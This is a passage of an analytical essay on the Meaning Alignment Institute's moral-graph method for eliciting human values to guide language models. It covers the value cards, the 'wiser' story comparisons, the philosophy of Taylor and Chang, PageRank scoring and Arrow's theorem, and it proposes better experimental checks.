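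The researchers' other evidence is a dialogue one of them had with GPT-4 about a child who doesn't want to take his prescribed Ritalin. GPT-4 retrieved cards from the trial and used them to shape its replies. The dialogue helps illustrate what a card can do, but it is a single conversation on a subject close to the parenting prompt.

A better test would add cards that are deliberately unsuitable. These should have the same format and the same warm tone as the real ones, so that people can reject them only for what they say. For the girl's question, one might be called "Joyful Competition" and list rivals who bring out your best and chances to beat your own record. Plenty of people do value that in sport, and almost nobody would want a model to bring it to a conversation about abortion. The software would have to choose all the cards at random, without the similarity filter. The two readings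 then make different predictions:

| Card on the screen | If good cards carry over | If people can't tell cards apart |
|---|---|---|
| From the participant's own prompt | Often picked | Often picked |
| From another prompt | Often picked | Often picked |
| Deliberately unsuitable | Seldom picked | Often picked |

Researchers could also include a deliberately empty card, such as one called "Doing Good" that lists opportunities to do the right thing. If participants picked it as often as the real cards, the detail in the real cards' lists wasn't influencing their choice. Researchers could then show people two replies to the girl, each written to follow a different card, and ask which card goes with which reply. If people can't do better than guessing, the cards don't contain much information.

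Some of this might be possible without a new trial. If participants couldn't tell the cards apart, each card's pick rate should differ from 38% only by chance. With about 34 showings per card, roughly two-thirds of the cards would then have pick rates between 30% and 46%. A much wider spread would show that people did tell the cards apart, although under this sampling rule some of the spread would come from different cards being shown to different people.

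### What people reveal when they have to rank

Psychologists and counsellors asked people to sort values long before language models existed, and several of their methods require a choice that people can avoid on the Institute's screen.

In the Value Survey that the psychologist Milton Rokeach developed in the 1960s, people rank 18 goals, such as freedom, equality and a comfortable life, by their importance as guiding principles. They then do the same for 18 ways of behaving, such as being honest or polite. Rokeach found that students at Michigan State University ranked freedom first on average and equality eleventh. If he had asked them to tick the values they thought important, many would presumably have ticked both, and he would have missed the gap between them. He then showed students these averages and suggested that they cared more about their own freedom than about other people's,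 which made some of them uncomfortable. But the items are only single words or short phrases, so two people who put freedom first may attend to different things.

The psychologist William Stephenson introduced the Q-sort in the 1930s. A participant places a pack of statements along a scale, for example from "least like my view" to "most like my view", with a fixed number of places at each point and only a few at the ends. The researcher then looks for groups of people who sorted the pack in similar ways. This could reveal a minority with a coherent outlook, which a list of popular cards tends to hide. But everyone has to sort the same pack, and sorting 85 detailed cards would take much longer than marking six.

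Card sorts used in counselling are closer to the Institute's interview. The Personal Values Card Sort, which William Miller and colleagues produced in 2001, has 83 cards that a client divides into piles by importance. The counsellor can then ask her to narrow the top pile to a handful and talk about why she kept those, since the piles don't record her reasons. Clients tend to call many values important on the first pass, so it is largely the narrowing that shows which ones matter most to them.

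In best-worst choice, which the choice researcher Jordan Louviere developed in the 1980s, a participant picks the best and worst items from a small set. It is probably the easiest of these methods to add to the existing screen. Six cards form 15 pairs. Picking the best card ranks it above the other five, and picking the worst ranks it below the remaining four, so two clicks give nine of the 15 comparisons. Marking two cards as wise gives at most eight, between the marked and unmarked cards, and only if leaving a card unmarked means the participant considers it less wise.

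*AI Risk Prioritization* (Citizens Foundation, 2023) reports a larger forced-choice exercise, held in June 2023, in which 1,000 Americans repeatedly chose between two statements about what would make AI safe for the public. Participants could also add their own statements, and they wrote 44 of the 136 in the pool, including all of the top five. So statements added later can still reach the top when people compare them directly with earlier ones.

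Making participants name a best and a worst card also gives them equal influence. When they can mark as many cards as they like, someone who marks five out of six affects the vote rates more than someone who marks only one. A vague card that nobody minds can also collect many marks, even though it may seldom be anyone's best.

Free selection records whether a participant finds a card acceptable at all, which a ranking does not. A participant who admires all six cards and one who dislikes all six could rank them identically. Participants could do both, first marking the cards they think are wise to consider and then naming the best and the worst.

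Even with a full ranking, a developer wouldn't know whether a model should follow only the higher-ranked card or both. Suppose a participant ranks finding a mentor above informed choice for the girl's question. The participant may think a good mentor would help the girl make an informed choice anyway, so the model needs only the first card. Or the participant may think the model should consider both cards and give the mentor more weight.

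## What makes one value a fuller version of another?

In the last stage of the American trial, participants compared two cards and judged whether someone who learned to live by one of them had moved on from the other. Developers are meant to use the answers to decide when a model needs only one card and when it needs both.

By Klingefjord and colleagues' definition, a person considers value A wiser than value B in a given context if, once she has learned to choose by A, she no longer needs to choose by B there. In their examples, B might become unnecessary because A clarifies what was really important about B, or because A balances B adequately with other important values. They also call A "more comprehensive". "Fuller" is a plainer word for the same relation, and it avoids suggesting that A is wise in general.

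It matters why someone no longer needs a value, because people can also stop needing one for bad reasons. A doctor might get so good at following protocols that she no longer looks for signs that a patient is frightened. She can get through her day without compassion guiding her choices, but she hasn't found a fuller value. Taylor writes in *Explanation and Practical Reason* that someone who stops caring about a goal that called for her commitment shows herself to be insensitive or worse, and the doctor's patients could fairly say that of her. Klingefjord and colleagues give two explanations of how a value can become unnecessary in the right way, but they introduce them with "e.g.", which leaves open what else would count.

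In August 2023, the Meaning Alignment Institute planned to ask people whether another value was "more comprehensive" than their own, so that a model could consider only that value. In the trial, participants instead read a short story, written by GPT-4, about someone who moved from one value to another, and judged whether the person had become wiser. The institute describes this judgment as a proxy for agreeing that the new value is more comprehensive.

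Most people will find the question about wisdom easier, but the two questions can have different answers. A new manager who learns to ask her staff what they think has probably become wiser, but she still needs to look for a decision she can defend to her own boss. Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge that their stories make people more likely to read "wiser" as intended, but don't guarantee it. "More comprehensive" would have caused its own confusion, because people might take it to mean "more general". The Institute doesn't want a value to win just by being vague. For example, "being a good parent" covers discipline, curiosity and everything else, but it doesn't help anyone choose between them.

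### How a change of mind can count as a gain

Taylor's 1989 working paper opens with the abortion debate. Some people find it obvious that a foetus is not a person, others that it is human and alive, and neither side can persuade the other. Many conclude from this that reason can't settle moral disputes. Taylor thinks they are wrong to ask for "criteria", meaning considerations that both sides have to accept and that are enough to show who is right. In a deep dispute, the points that both sides accept don't settle the matter, and one side rejects any point that would.

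Taylor suggests comparing two positions, X and Y, with each other instead of measuring each against an outside standard. If someone can convincingly explain the move from X to Y as an advance in understanding, and nobody can explain the reverse move as plausibly, then Y is better than X, even without agreed criteria. Taylor takes this idea from Alasdair MacIntyre's work on the history of science and describes three ways to argue for such a move.

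One way to show that value Y is a fuller version of value X is to show that Y explains X's failures. Followers of Aristotle believed that nothing moves without a mover, so they struggled to explain what keeps a cannonball going after it leaves the cannon. Galileo's successors assumed that continued motion needs no explanation, which solved the problem and also showed why the Aristotelians had been stuck.

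Another way to argue for a newer view over an older one is to point to a success that the older view can't explain. Premodern science tried to find our proper place in a meaningful order, and by that standard the power to manipulate nature mattered little. But the older view also implied that this power would stay small. When it became enormous, defenders of the older view couldn't explain why.

Taylor's remaining argument is the closest to what Klingefjord and colleagues call clarifying. Sometimes we know that a change is a gain because it corrects a mistake. Joe isn't sure that he loves Anne, because he also resents her and has confusedly assumed that nobody can love and resent the same person. Once he sees that this is possible, he is sure that he loves her. Pete screams at his parents and feels cheated. He later realises he had believed that the family owed him more because he was the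 eldest child, a principle he would never have accepted if he had put it into words. Each knows that he understands himself better than before, even without a theory of love or fairness.

The argument shows only that Y is better than X, and something else may turn out to be better than both. This suits a project like the Institute's, which can collect many small comparisons without first deciding what the highest good is. But the argument succeeds only if Joe and Pete recognise their own mistakes. Taylor allows a friend or a social worker to suggest the mistake, but Joe or Pete must still accept the suggestion. In the trial, a character in a story recognised the mistake, and GPT-4 wrote that part of the story.

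### How two values can fit under a third

The idea of balancing comes from *All Things Considered* (2004), in which the philosopher Ruth Chang asks how people can judge one option better overall when each is better in some respects. Suppose a committee has to choose between two philosophers, one more original and the other with a better sense of history. It can prefer the original one because it is judging philosophical talent, which includes both qualities and determines how much each counts. Chang proposes that a more comprehensive value, usually one without a name, also determines the relative importance of very different considerations, such as cost, taste and health when choosing lunch.

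Chang defends the idea of a value without a name, which sounds suspicious, by imagining a conversation in 1950 between two secretaries comparing their bosses' behaviour. They agree that demanding sexual favours in exchange for keeping a job is worse than treating predatory behaviour as a joke. They are thinking of exploitation, condescension and lack of respect, and would deny that anything unites these. We would now say that they were talking about sexual harassment, and that their judgements about it could be right or wrong before anyone had the term.

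Chang admits that people can also stitch values together arbitrarily, and calls the results "Frankenstein" values. For example, someone could combine the usefulness of a corkscrew, the beauty of an equation and the taste of sea urchin into one value, but nobody would know how to decide which of the three was best overall. Saying that the equation's beauty counts ten times as much as the taste wouldn't help. A person can be mistaken about the weights in a genuine comprehensive value, but choosing different weights for a Frankenstein value isn't a mistake.

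A useful test for a card is whether it balances the values it mentions. A card called "Compassionate Truth" that listed only chances to be honest and chances to be kind would fail. To balance the two, it would have to list things that show which one the situation calls for, such as signs that someone already suspects the truth or is about to make a bad decision without it.

The Institute's relation is stricter than Chang's in one respect. For Chang, the parts of a fuller value still count, so a committee that judges philosophical talent must still consider originality. By the Institute's definition, a person who has the fuller value no longer needs the old one. A fuller card must therefore include whatever mattered in the old card, or the model will lose it.

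Chang also explains how the qualities of specific options weigh against each other in specific circumstances. But an edge, the Institute's term for a recorded agreement that one value is fuller than another, ranks two kinds of value across every situation that fits a short label. Chang's *Putting Together Morality and Well-Being* also sets aside theories in which a value gets its weight by being the output of a neutral procedure. If she is right, voters can at best notice that one value is fuller than another, because a vote can't make it so.

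### Clarifying, balancing and changing the subject

Klingefjord and colleagues contrast both kinds of gain with a "shift in focus", in which someone decides that something fundamentally different is important. The difference is easiest to see with one person in one situation, such as a man whose friend has asked him whether her plan to open a café will work.

| Relation | What he used to look for | What he looks for now | Is the new value fuller? |
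|---|---|---|---|
| Clarifying | Chances to tell her everything he thinks | Ways she might be misled | Yes. Not misleading her was the point of telling her everything |
| Balancing | Ways she might be misled | Moments when she can hear the truth and use it | Yes. He is still honest with her, and he also considers her feelings |
| Shift of focus | Ways she might be misled | Ways to cheer her up | No. He now cares about something else |

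The man can't say that cheering her up serves the purpose that honesty used to serve, even if he has good reasons for doing it and is right that it matters more today.

It is unclear how well the trial separated these cases. According to the Institute's report, participants could answer that the new value was "an unrelated or parallel concern". The later paper lists only "yes", "no" and "not sure". If those were the options, a "no" could mean either that the character had become less wise or that his new value addressed a different concern.

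### From discipline to curiosity

The designers illustrate the distinction with three values from the prompt about the ten-year-old who won't do his homework. Participants agreed that moving from "Inspiring Discipline" to "Igniting Curiosity" was a gain in wisdom when motivation is an issue. They also agreed that igniting curiosity was neither better nor worse than fostering a healthy family environment. Klingefjord and colleagues explain that discipline and curiosity both serve the same good, such as a sense of achievement, and that curiosity serves it more effectively. A parent who moved from curiosity to the family environment would have decided that a different good was important.

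The discipline card lists inspiring examples of discipline, role models who embody it, strategies for instilling it, and the sense of achievement from disciplined actions. The curiosity card lists none of these, so curiosity doesn't include discipline and isn't more comprehensive in Chang's sense. If moving from discipline to curiosity is a gain, it must be because curiosity clarifies what was important about discipline.

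In the story participants read, the narrator used to rely on routines and often felt exhausted and uninspired. Then a chat with a friend about astronomy led to hours of happy, unforced research. The narrator concludes that curiosity can lead to growth and achievement in a more enjoyable and sustainable way. This is believable, but the narrator seems to be an adult with a new hobby, whereas the boy has to finish homework he didn't choose.

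The designers' explanation also fits badly with their own definition of a value as something that matters beyond its usefulness. If curiosity is better because it leads to achievement more effectively, then both values are means to achievement. Some parents admire people who keep going when a task is tedious, and want their son to be like that even if he could achieve just as much otherwise, so a better route to achievement doesn't replace what they care about. A vote on a story also can't settle whether curiosity is the better route for a ten-year-old, because that is a factual question about children.

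Taylor's test requires that nobody can tell an equally good story in the other direction. One attempt at such a story is about a mother who encouraged every interest her son had. He took up the guitar, then chess, then programming, and dropped each one as soon as it got hard. She realised that she had valued his curiosity because she hoped it would take him somewhere, and that it never would until he learned to keep going. This story seems about as plausible as the one about astronomy.

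The Institute can reply that disagreement about direction led it to drop only two of the 71 possible edges with enough votes to consider. But someone who accepted the astronomy story might also have accepted the one about the guitar. Showing each story to half of the participants would be a simple test of this.

A narrower and more convincing defence is that the edge applies only when motivation is an issue, so it doesn't imply that curiosity is always better than discipline. Some parents surely do discover that the routines they imposed to make their son care about his work were making him care less. Like Pete, they have corrected a mistake. Other parents want discipline for its own sake, and they disagree with the first group about how to bring up a child. An edge shows that most voters approved of the move, but not how many were correcting a mistake and how many were taking a side in that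 disagreement.

The supposed shift of focus, from curiosity to a healthy family environment, is no more secure. Suppose a father turned every interest his son had into a project, until their evenings felt like lessons. He then realized that he had wanted the boy to be happy and absorbed at home, and that this happened more often when the family got on well. In that case, the move seems like clarifying. Whether a move counts as clarifying or as a shift of focus depends on how broadly someone describes the good that the two values share. Discipline and curiosity might share "a sense of achievement", while all three values share "a child who is doing well". Klingefjord and colleagues give no rule for deciding how broad the description should be.

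They could let the person who made the change say whether it clarified the old value or shifted focus. If the father says he wanted a happy home all along, he has clarified his value, and if he says he now wants something different, he has shifted focus. This fits Taylor's account, but it relies on the father's memory of what he used to want, which may have changed when he changed his mind.

### Is the relation one-way, transitive and tied to a context?

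For ranking values, it helps if two values can't each count as fuller than the other. The Institute's definition doesn't guarantee this, because two values can each make the other unnecessary. For example, one counsellor might look for what a client fears and another for what she hopes for. If each ends up noticing everything the other would have, neither value is fuller. Chang's relation between whole and part applies in only one direction, since originality is part of philosophical talent. The Institute's explanation of why the old value became unnecessary needs to apply in only one direction too.

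A ranking is also much easier to build if fullness is transitive, meaning that if B is fuller than A and C is fuller than B, then C is fuller than A. The Meaning Alignment Institute argued for something like this in 2023. Suppose Alice thinks Betty's value is more comprehensive than her own, and Betty thinks the same of Carla's. Then it might be reasonable to count Alice as supporting Carla's value too, because Alice has said that Betty is wise about this, and Betty should therefore be a good judge of Carla's value. But Alice has endorsed only Betty's value, and she can see that it improves on her own without trusting Betty to judge what would improve on it further.

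Even in one person's chain of values, a later value may not do everything an earlier one did. A mother who used to check that her son had done his homework might learn to take a real interest in his work, and no longer need to check because he shows her what he has done. Later she realises that much of her interest was hovering, so she learns to give him room to run his own life and stops asking. Now nobody notices when the homework isn't done, and she may need to start checking again. Giving him room replaced taking an interest, which had replaced checking, but giving him room doesn't do what checking did.

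This can happen when a new value only clarifies the last one, because each step can keep a different part of what mattered. It couldn't happen if each new value contained everything important in the one before. Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge that they assume some transitivity. They think it holds for at least one step and call for more research.

The restriction to a context is easier to defend, because what matters more varies with the situation. Chang points out that the low price of a sandwich counts for more if you have twenty dollars in your pocket than if your wallet is full. But the contexts in the trial were short phrases, and one of them, "When motivation is an issue", fits the night before an exam, a long summer holiday, and a boy who has lost interest in everything because he is depressed. Discipline might help before the exam and curiosity in the summer, while the depressed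 boy probably needs something else first. Narrower contexts would separate these cases but would require many more comparisons.

Some gains in understanding don't seem tied to a particular context. Taylor thinks that people's understanding improved when they came to see each human being as worthy of respect, and that this supports women's claim to equal status. It would be odd to limit that gain to a context such as "when hiring staff". The Institute's format is better suited to knowledge of how to handle particular situations, such as comforting someone in distress.

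### When there may be no fuller value

Sometimes neither card will be fuller, possibly because the two values are incommensurable. Philosophers use this word in several ways, but in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values*, it means that nobody can rank the two, even roughly. Chang's *Introduction* to a 1997 volume on the subject notes that the debate is mostly about options that people choose between, but the worry applies to cards as well. If two values can't be ranked, people asked which is fuller may give arbitrary answers.

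Chang (1997), in *Incomparability and Practical Reason*, argues that things that bear value are never incomparable. This seems to help the Institute, but another part of her view makes rankings harder to find. In *Parity, Imprecise Comparability, and the Repugnant Conclusion*, she rejects the common assumption that if two things are comparable, one must be better or they must be equally good, and adds that they can also be "on a par".

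A common example is whether Mozart or Michelangelo was more creative. Neither seems more creative than the other. But they don't seem exactly equal either, because if they were, a slightly more creative Mozart would have been more creative than Michelangelo, and that seems wrong. Creativity is a single comprehensive value that covers both men, yet it doesn't rank one above the other. So even when a balancing value exists, it may not settle which of two considerations a model should put first.

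Curiosity and a healthy family environment could well be on a par. If so, Klingefjord and colleagues are right to record no edge and let the model use its discretion. But the 85 cards in the trial form 3,570 pairs, the finished graph has 100 edges, and participants probably never compared most of the rest. A developer looking at the graph therefore can't tell whether two unconnected values are on a par, incomparable or untested.

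Isaiah Berlin, the historian of ideas, argued that genuine goods such as liberty and equality can conflict, and that choosing between them can involve a loss that nothing makes up for. In *Value Theory* (2014), Thomas Hurka defends a form of pluralism, the view that there are many basic values. He thinks a theory is more appealing when it unifies our values, but that it shouldn't do so by ignoring values that seem compelling. He finds it hard to see them all reducing to one.

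In *Putting Together Morality and Well-Being*, Chang says that no single value resolves every conflict between morality and a person's own interests, but that each conflict reason can resolve has some comprehensive value that resolves it. This leaves open how many conflicts reason can resolve, so it is compatible with a good deal of pluralism and doesn't support the assumption in the Institute's 2023 design that people can find a win-win balance and agree on it.

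Some philosophers doubt that comprehensive values are needed even when a conflict can be resolved. James Okapal's *Problematic Arguments For Comprehensive Values* challenges Chang's case for them. On the rival approach, the weights come from the conflicting values themselves, perhaps with help from principles or the purpose of the choice. If that is correct, a good balancing card contains sound advice about when to be honest and when to be kind, but nobody has discovered a third value behind the two. The Institute could accept this without changing much, since a model can follow the advice either way.

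Berlin's objection would matter more. The Institute accepts that some conflicts have no balancing value, but it describes them as power struggles in which one group has to lose. Goods can also conflict within one person. The girl who asks about abortion may be torn between her faith and the life she had planned, even if nobody is pressuring her, and she may lose something important whatever she does.

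The best reply is that a chatbot needs only a good way of talking to the girl and doesn't have to resolve her conflict. People who disagree about abortion may still agree that she should have someone experienced to turn to. This is a reasonable defence of the method as a way to guide a model, but much weaker support for the designers' claim that many conflicts of value are illusory, because the girl's conflict remains after everyone has agreed on how to advise her.

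### Converts in both directions

The woman whose interview produced the "Religious Adherence" card said that she had matured in her faith since she was pro-choice and more concerned about herself. If she no longer needs her old way of choosing, she has found a fuller value by her own judgment. A second, hypothetical woman might have grown up obeying her church, mostly out of fear of disapproval, then learned to follow her conscience and no longer needed obedience. The definition depends on what each person considers wiser, so it fits both women, and their edges would point in opposite directions.

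It is hard to decide between the two positions using Taylor's comparison, because each woman can convincingly explain the other's view as one she has outgrown. The believer can say the other woman's view comes from the selfishness she herself once had, and the other woman can say the believer's view comes from the fear she used to feel.

But both could have improved their positions, because Taylor claims only that a person's new position is better than the one she left. The believer had not thought enough about other people, and the other woman had never asked what she herself believed. They began with different mistakes and needed different corrections, so a third value might keep what both learned. "Faith-anchored personal growth", which participants judged wiser than "Religious Adherence", is a plausible candidate because it directs the model to the user's personal relationship with her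 faith and to the importance of her conscience.

This works for what the women learned about how to make a decision, but not for what they would argue about. The believer thinks abortion is murder, and the other woman may think it is not. They can't both be right, and each woman's feeling that she has grown doesn't help to decide which of them is. Taylor accepts that reason may be unable to settle some disputes, and says we have to try in each case and see.

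An edge would be better evidence of a gain if it came with a statement of the mistake the move corrected. The Institute could then ask people who still hold the old value whether they recognise that mistake in themselves. A parent who believes in discipline might agree that she had confused obedience with caring about the work. Or she might say that she had never confused them and wanted both.

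## How do the comparisons become a ranking?

Before a developer can train a model on these judgements, it must rank the cards to know which one should guide the reply to the girl. In the American trial, a language model proposed pairs of cards, participants judged them, and the Institute's software determined which judgements counted as agreement. The PageRank algorithm then turned the agreements into scores.

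### From two cards to a story

GPT-4 prepared the comparisons in the background while people were still taking part. It grouped cards when one might be a fuller version of another. For a pair of cards from the same group, it answered questions as a person who had moved from one value to the other: what both values were really about, what had become clearer about the old one, and how the items on the old card had changed. After answering these questions, it wrote the story.

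Klingefjord and colleagues print GPT-4's answers for the move from "Inspiring Discipline" to "Igniting Curiosity". GPT-4 wrote that both values were about achievement and personal growth, and that curiosity can drive these more powerfully than discipline alone. It then went through the discipline card, writing that curious people can be inspiring examples too and that following your curiosity can bring an even greater sense of achievement. Participants saw the two cards and the finished story about astronomy, but not these answers.

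That seems a missed opportunity, because GPT-4's answer about what had become clearer nearly states the mistake that the move supposedly corrected. A parent could dispute that answer more easily than a pleasant story.

Each participant judged three stories. As on the selection screen, the software chose the stories closest to her own card, so people whose cards were about faith mostly decided how the cards about faith relate to each other. This makes good use of their experience, but it means that an edge records agreement among people with similar concerns, and Americans in general might see the same pair differently. A card that GPT-4 never pairs with another is never compared, so it stays at the bottom of the ranking however good it is.

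### When a pair becomes an edge

The Meaning Alignment Institute's October 2023 report and the 2024 paper differ on the rule for making an edge, as they do on the answers that participants could give. In the paper, an edge needs a majority who agree that one value is wiser. The report, which lists four possible answers, adds further conditions:

- If a substantial minority thinks the edge should point the other way, the software drops it.
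- The answers must have low entropy, meaning that they are not spread widely over the four options.
- The software makes no edge where a loop would form.

Calculating entropy means multiplying the share of people who gave each answer by the base-2 logarithm of one divided by that share, then adding up the results. The total is 0 if everyone gives the same answer and 2 if people split evenly among four answers. Low entropy doesn't always mean that people agree, as these invented results for two pairs of cards show.

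| Answers from 15 people | Pair 1 | Pair 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Became wiser | 12 | 8 |
| Became less wise | 1 | 0 |
| Unrelated concern | 1 | 7 |
| Not sure | 1 | 0 |
| Entropy | 1.04 | 1.00 |

For Pair 1, 80% of people agree the person became wiser. For Pair 2, nearly half think the person changed the subject. But Pair 2 has the lower entropy and no opposing votes, so a strict enough cutoff would accept it and reject Pair 1. The Institute's report doesn't give its cutoffs and refers readers to the code. A minimum share of "wiser" answers, such as two-thirds, would be simpler and would correctly accept Pair 1 and reject Pair 2.

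In the paper, people could answer only yes, no or not sure. With those options, the seven who saw an unrelated concern would presumably have said no, and Pair 2 would have looked like a close dispute.

The published counts don't quite match either.

| | Report, October 2023 | Paper, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the graph | 71 candidate edges with enough votes to consider | 85 cards and 100 edges |
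| Disagreements | 2 candidate edges dropped because people disagreed about direction | About 4% of the time, no recommendation between two values |
| Loops | No edges where a loop would form | One small cycle, whose edges the researchers ignored |

Dropping two of 71 candidates leaves 69 edges, not 100. The paper may reach 100 by counting a pair once for each context, or by accepting pairs with fewer votes. Two out of 71 is just under 3%, which is close to the paper's 4%, but the two percentages may not measure the same thing. By either figure, participants seldom disagreed openly about which way an edge should point.

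### Fifteen votes per edge, at best

The trial had few judgements for a graph of this size. If all 500 people judged three stories each, they made 1,500 judgements, fewer than one for every two of the 3,570 possible pairs, even before dividing them among contexts. GPT-4's grouping helped by concentrating the judgements on pairs that seemed related. But even if every judgement had gone to one of the 100 edges that were kept, each would have had only 15 on average.

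With 15 votes, a 70% majority has a margin of error of about 23 percentage points, so true support could be anywhere from 47% to 93%, which includes an even split. A near-unanimous vote is much more informative. If all 15 people agree, support among similar people is probably at least 80%.

Small errors also add up when a ranking depends on several edges in a row. If each edge has a 90% chance of pointing the right way, all three edges in a chain are right only about 73% of the time.

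### How PageRank scores the cards

Google's founders developed PageRank to rank web pages. A page scores well if many pages link to it, and better still if those pages also score well. Klingefjord and colleagues apply PageRank to the moral graph by treating each edge as a link from a value to a fuller one, and use it to find the winning values for each context.

A card's PageRank score is the share of time that an imaginary reader would spend on it in the long run. The reader starts on a random card. At each step, she follows an edge to a fuller card with a probability of 0.85, the usual damping factor, and otherwise jumps to a card at random. From a card with no onward edge, she always jumps at random.

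The trial produced a chain that makes a good example. According to the Meaning Alignment Institute, participants agreed that giving users a bulleted list of viewpoints (A) is less wise than helping them explore their options (B), and that helping them think critically about the different perspectives (C) is wiser still. Suppose these are the only three cards, with one edge from A to B and one from B to C. The scores follow in a few steps:

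1. Random jumps bring the same amount of time to every card. Call it *b*. Since no edge leads to A, its score is just *b*.
2. B gets *b* plus 85% of A's score, which makes 1.85*b*.
3. C gets *b* plus 85% of B's score, which makes about 2.57*b*.
4. The scores have to add up to 1, so *b* is about 0.18. A scores 0.18, B scores 0.34 and C scores 0.47.

C wins, and it would still win if far more people had marked A on the selection screen, because PageRank uses only the edges. Klingefjord and colleagues compare this to filling an unusual job. You could ask everyone in the world to vote for a candidate, or ask everyone for the best person they know and follow the referrals. The second method would surely find a better candidate. But people know the person they refer, whereas participants in the trial might have seen both cards for the first time in the story.

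PageRank can also rank a card above one that participants judged fuller. Suppose a fourth card, D, has no edges at first, and participants then decide that D is fuller than B too.

| Card | Score before the edge from B to D | Score after |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| B | 0.29 | 0.29 |
| C | 0.40 | 0.28 |
| D | 0.16 | 0.28 |

The imaginary reader can now move from B to either C or D, so each gets only half of what B passes on. B finishes first, although participants judged both C and D to be fuller than B. A card can also outrank a fuller one when many other cards lead to it. If seven cards each have a single edge to B, and only B has an edge to C, then B scores 0.333 and C scores 0.331.

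This probably matters in practice. A graph with 100 edges and 85 cards must have some cards with more than one edge leading onward, although those edges may belong to different contexts. The mistake would matter most under one of the training methods that Klingefjord and colleagues suggest, in which a reward model learns from the order of all the values in a context. The model would then learn to score replies that follow B above replies that follow C, which is the opposite of what participants said.

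One alternative is to use only cards that have no edge leading to a fuller one. That fits the definition of a fuller value better, but a single mistaken edge could then eliminate an excellent card, and every card that nobody had compared would qualify. A developer could instead check whether any edge leads from the PageRank winner to a fuller card. If so, the developer should at least look at that card before training a model on the winner.

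### How far should a vote travel?

PageRank relies on transitivity when it ranks C above A. People judged the steps from A to B and from B to C, but perhaps nobody judged the step from A to C.

In its August 2023 design, the Meaning Alignment Institute proposed a setting, *h*, to limit how far up a chain of values the software would look for winners. The Institute saw a possible trade-off between legitimacy and wisdom. Counting only the values that people had themselves expressed, selected or identified as fuller would be most legitimate. Looking further up could find wiser values, but fewer people would have directly endorsed them. The Institute hoped to find a setting that made the model wiser than most users would expect while its behaviour still seemed grounded in their contributions.

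PageRank's damping factor has a similar but more gradual effect. It reduces a vote's influence with each step, without cutting it off at a fixed distance. A passes 85% of its score to B, and B passes on 85% of that, so about 72% of A's score reaches C.

The Institute originally argued that votes could carry over from one value to another because Alice can trust Betty to judge what would improve on Betty's own value. In the trial, though, people could judge whether C was fuller than B without holding B themselves, as long as they had a card close enough for the software to show them the story. Alice would then be relying on someone who may never have chosen by Betty's value, which is a weaker reason to count Alice as supporting C.

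Klingefjord and colleagues think the assumption seems to hold for at least one step, because most participants accepted their own card's position between a card that others judged less wise and one that others judged wiser. But this question asked participants only about neighbouring cards. A better test would show the same person the stories from A to B, from B to C and from A to C. Since each participant judged three stories anyway, this would have taken no extra time.

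Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Do large language models rank moral values?*, cite a study that found transitivity in human moral judgement, which gives some reason to expect people to pass this test. But their own experiment, on five language models, found that answers about pairs don't always combine into a ranking. They asked each model which of two moral violations was worse, using seven kinds of violation, such as disloyalty or physical harm. Each model judged all 21 pairings in 12 versions, which varied the severity of the violations and the order of the options. Only 36 of the 60 resulting sets of choices fitted a single ranking.

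When Wasson and colleagues averaged each model's answers, four of the five models seemed to have a clear ranking. For three of those four, the average ranking matched none of the sets of answers it was calculated from. The models answered without step-by-step reasoning, and people may well be more consistent. But averaging can produce a clear ranking from inconsistent answers, whether they come from models or people. An orderly moral graph therefore doesn't show that any participant ranks her values in that order, and three judgements per person are too few to tell whether she does.

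### Did expertise rise to the top?

Klingefjord and colleagues hope that passing votes up the chain will bring out expertise without anyone choosing the experts in advance. They tested this on the abortion question by treating relevant life experience as expertise. A language model searched the interviews for people who said they had had or considered an abortion. It found 60 such interviews, which had produced 20 distinct values. The most common was "Informed Autonomy", which came from 22% of these interviews (about 13).

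The researchers then tracked this card's rank as they added edges from more participants. The card rose to the top under PageRank but fell slightly when they ranked cards by direct votes.

You would expect this if people don't always pick the wisest card from a list but recognise it when they compare it with another. The two methods also did give different results on the same data. But Klingefjord and colleagues define an expert value as one expressed by somebody with the relevant experience, and all 20 values fit that definition. If the 85 cards came about equally from the three prompts, roughly 28 came from the abortion question. Most of those would be expert values, and even a random ranking would probably put an expert value first.

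It would help to know how often people without this experience expressed the same value. If "Informed Autonomy" also came from 22% of their conversations, its rise shows that PageRank favoured a popular value, not that it identified expertise.

People with experience also disagree. The woman behind the "Religious Adherence" card, who said she would once have chosen an abortion, might well count as one of the 60, yet other participants judged a different card wiser than hers. Women who value informed choice and women who regret having thought that way can both speak from experience, but the test is based only on the most common value among them.

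The paper's abstract says that the process "often" brings expert values to the top, but one card on one question is little evidence for that. A reader of *new paper on aligning ai with human values* asked whether the researchers had collected data on what happens when they vary the process. The Institute has released data from the trial, so someone could check this by adding the participants in many different random orders, changing the cutoffs for an edge and tracking all 20 values. If the expert values usually did better under PageRank than under direct votes, and other values didn't, the claim would be much stronger.

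### Loops, Arrow and Sen

A graph can't provide a ranking if its edges form a circle. This can happen even when every voter is consistent, as the Marquis de Condorcet showed in the eighteenth century. Suppose three people rank three values for the girl's question.

| | Fullest | Next | Least full |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | Finding a mentor | Informed choice | Conscience |
| Ben | Informed choice | Conscience | Finding a mentor |
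| Cal | Conscience | Finding a mentor | Informed choice |

Ann and Cal put finding a mentor above informed choice. Ann and Ben put informed choice above conscience. Ben and Cal put conscience above finding a mentor. Each comparison has a two-thirds majority, and together they form a loop.

The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that the difficulty goes well beyond majority voting. Suppose you want a rule that turns any set of individual rankings of three or more options into a group ranking. You might reasonably ask for the following:

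- The group ranking covers all the options and has no loops.
- If everyone puts X above Y, so does the group.
- The group's order of X and Y depends only on how individuals order those two.
- No single person's ranking always decides the result.

Arrow showed that no rule can meet all of these conditions.

Klingefjord and colleagues quote the economist Amartya Sen, who concluded from Arrow's theorem that social choice probably needs a broader base of information. In Sen's work, the missing information is largely about how well off different people are. Klingefjord and colleagues instead suggest adding the values behind people's preferences, how those values relate to each other, and the contexts in which they apply. They believe this can overcome the problem Arrow's theorem poses, but leave the full argument for later work.

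Separating contexts removes the loop if people were thinking of different situations. Perhaps finding a mentor matters most when the girl has nobody to talk to, and informed choice when she has been misled about the facts. Within a single context, however, each edge still depends on a vote about two cards, so Ann, Ben and Cal would produce the same loop again. Edelman and colleagues contrast graph algorithms with voting, but the process still relies on votes to create the graph.

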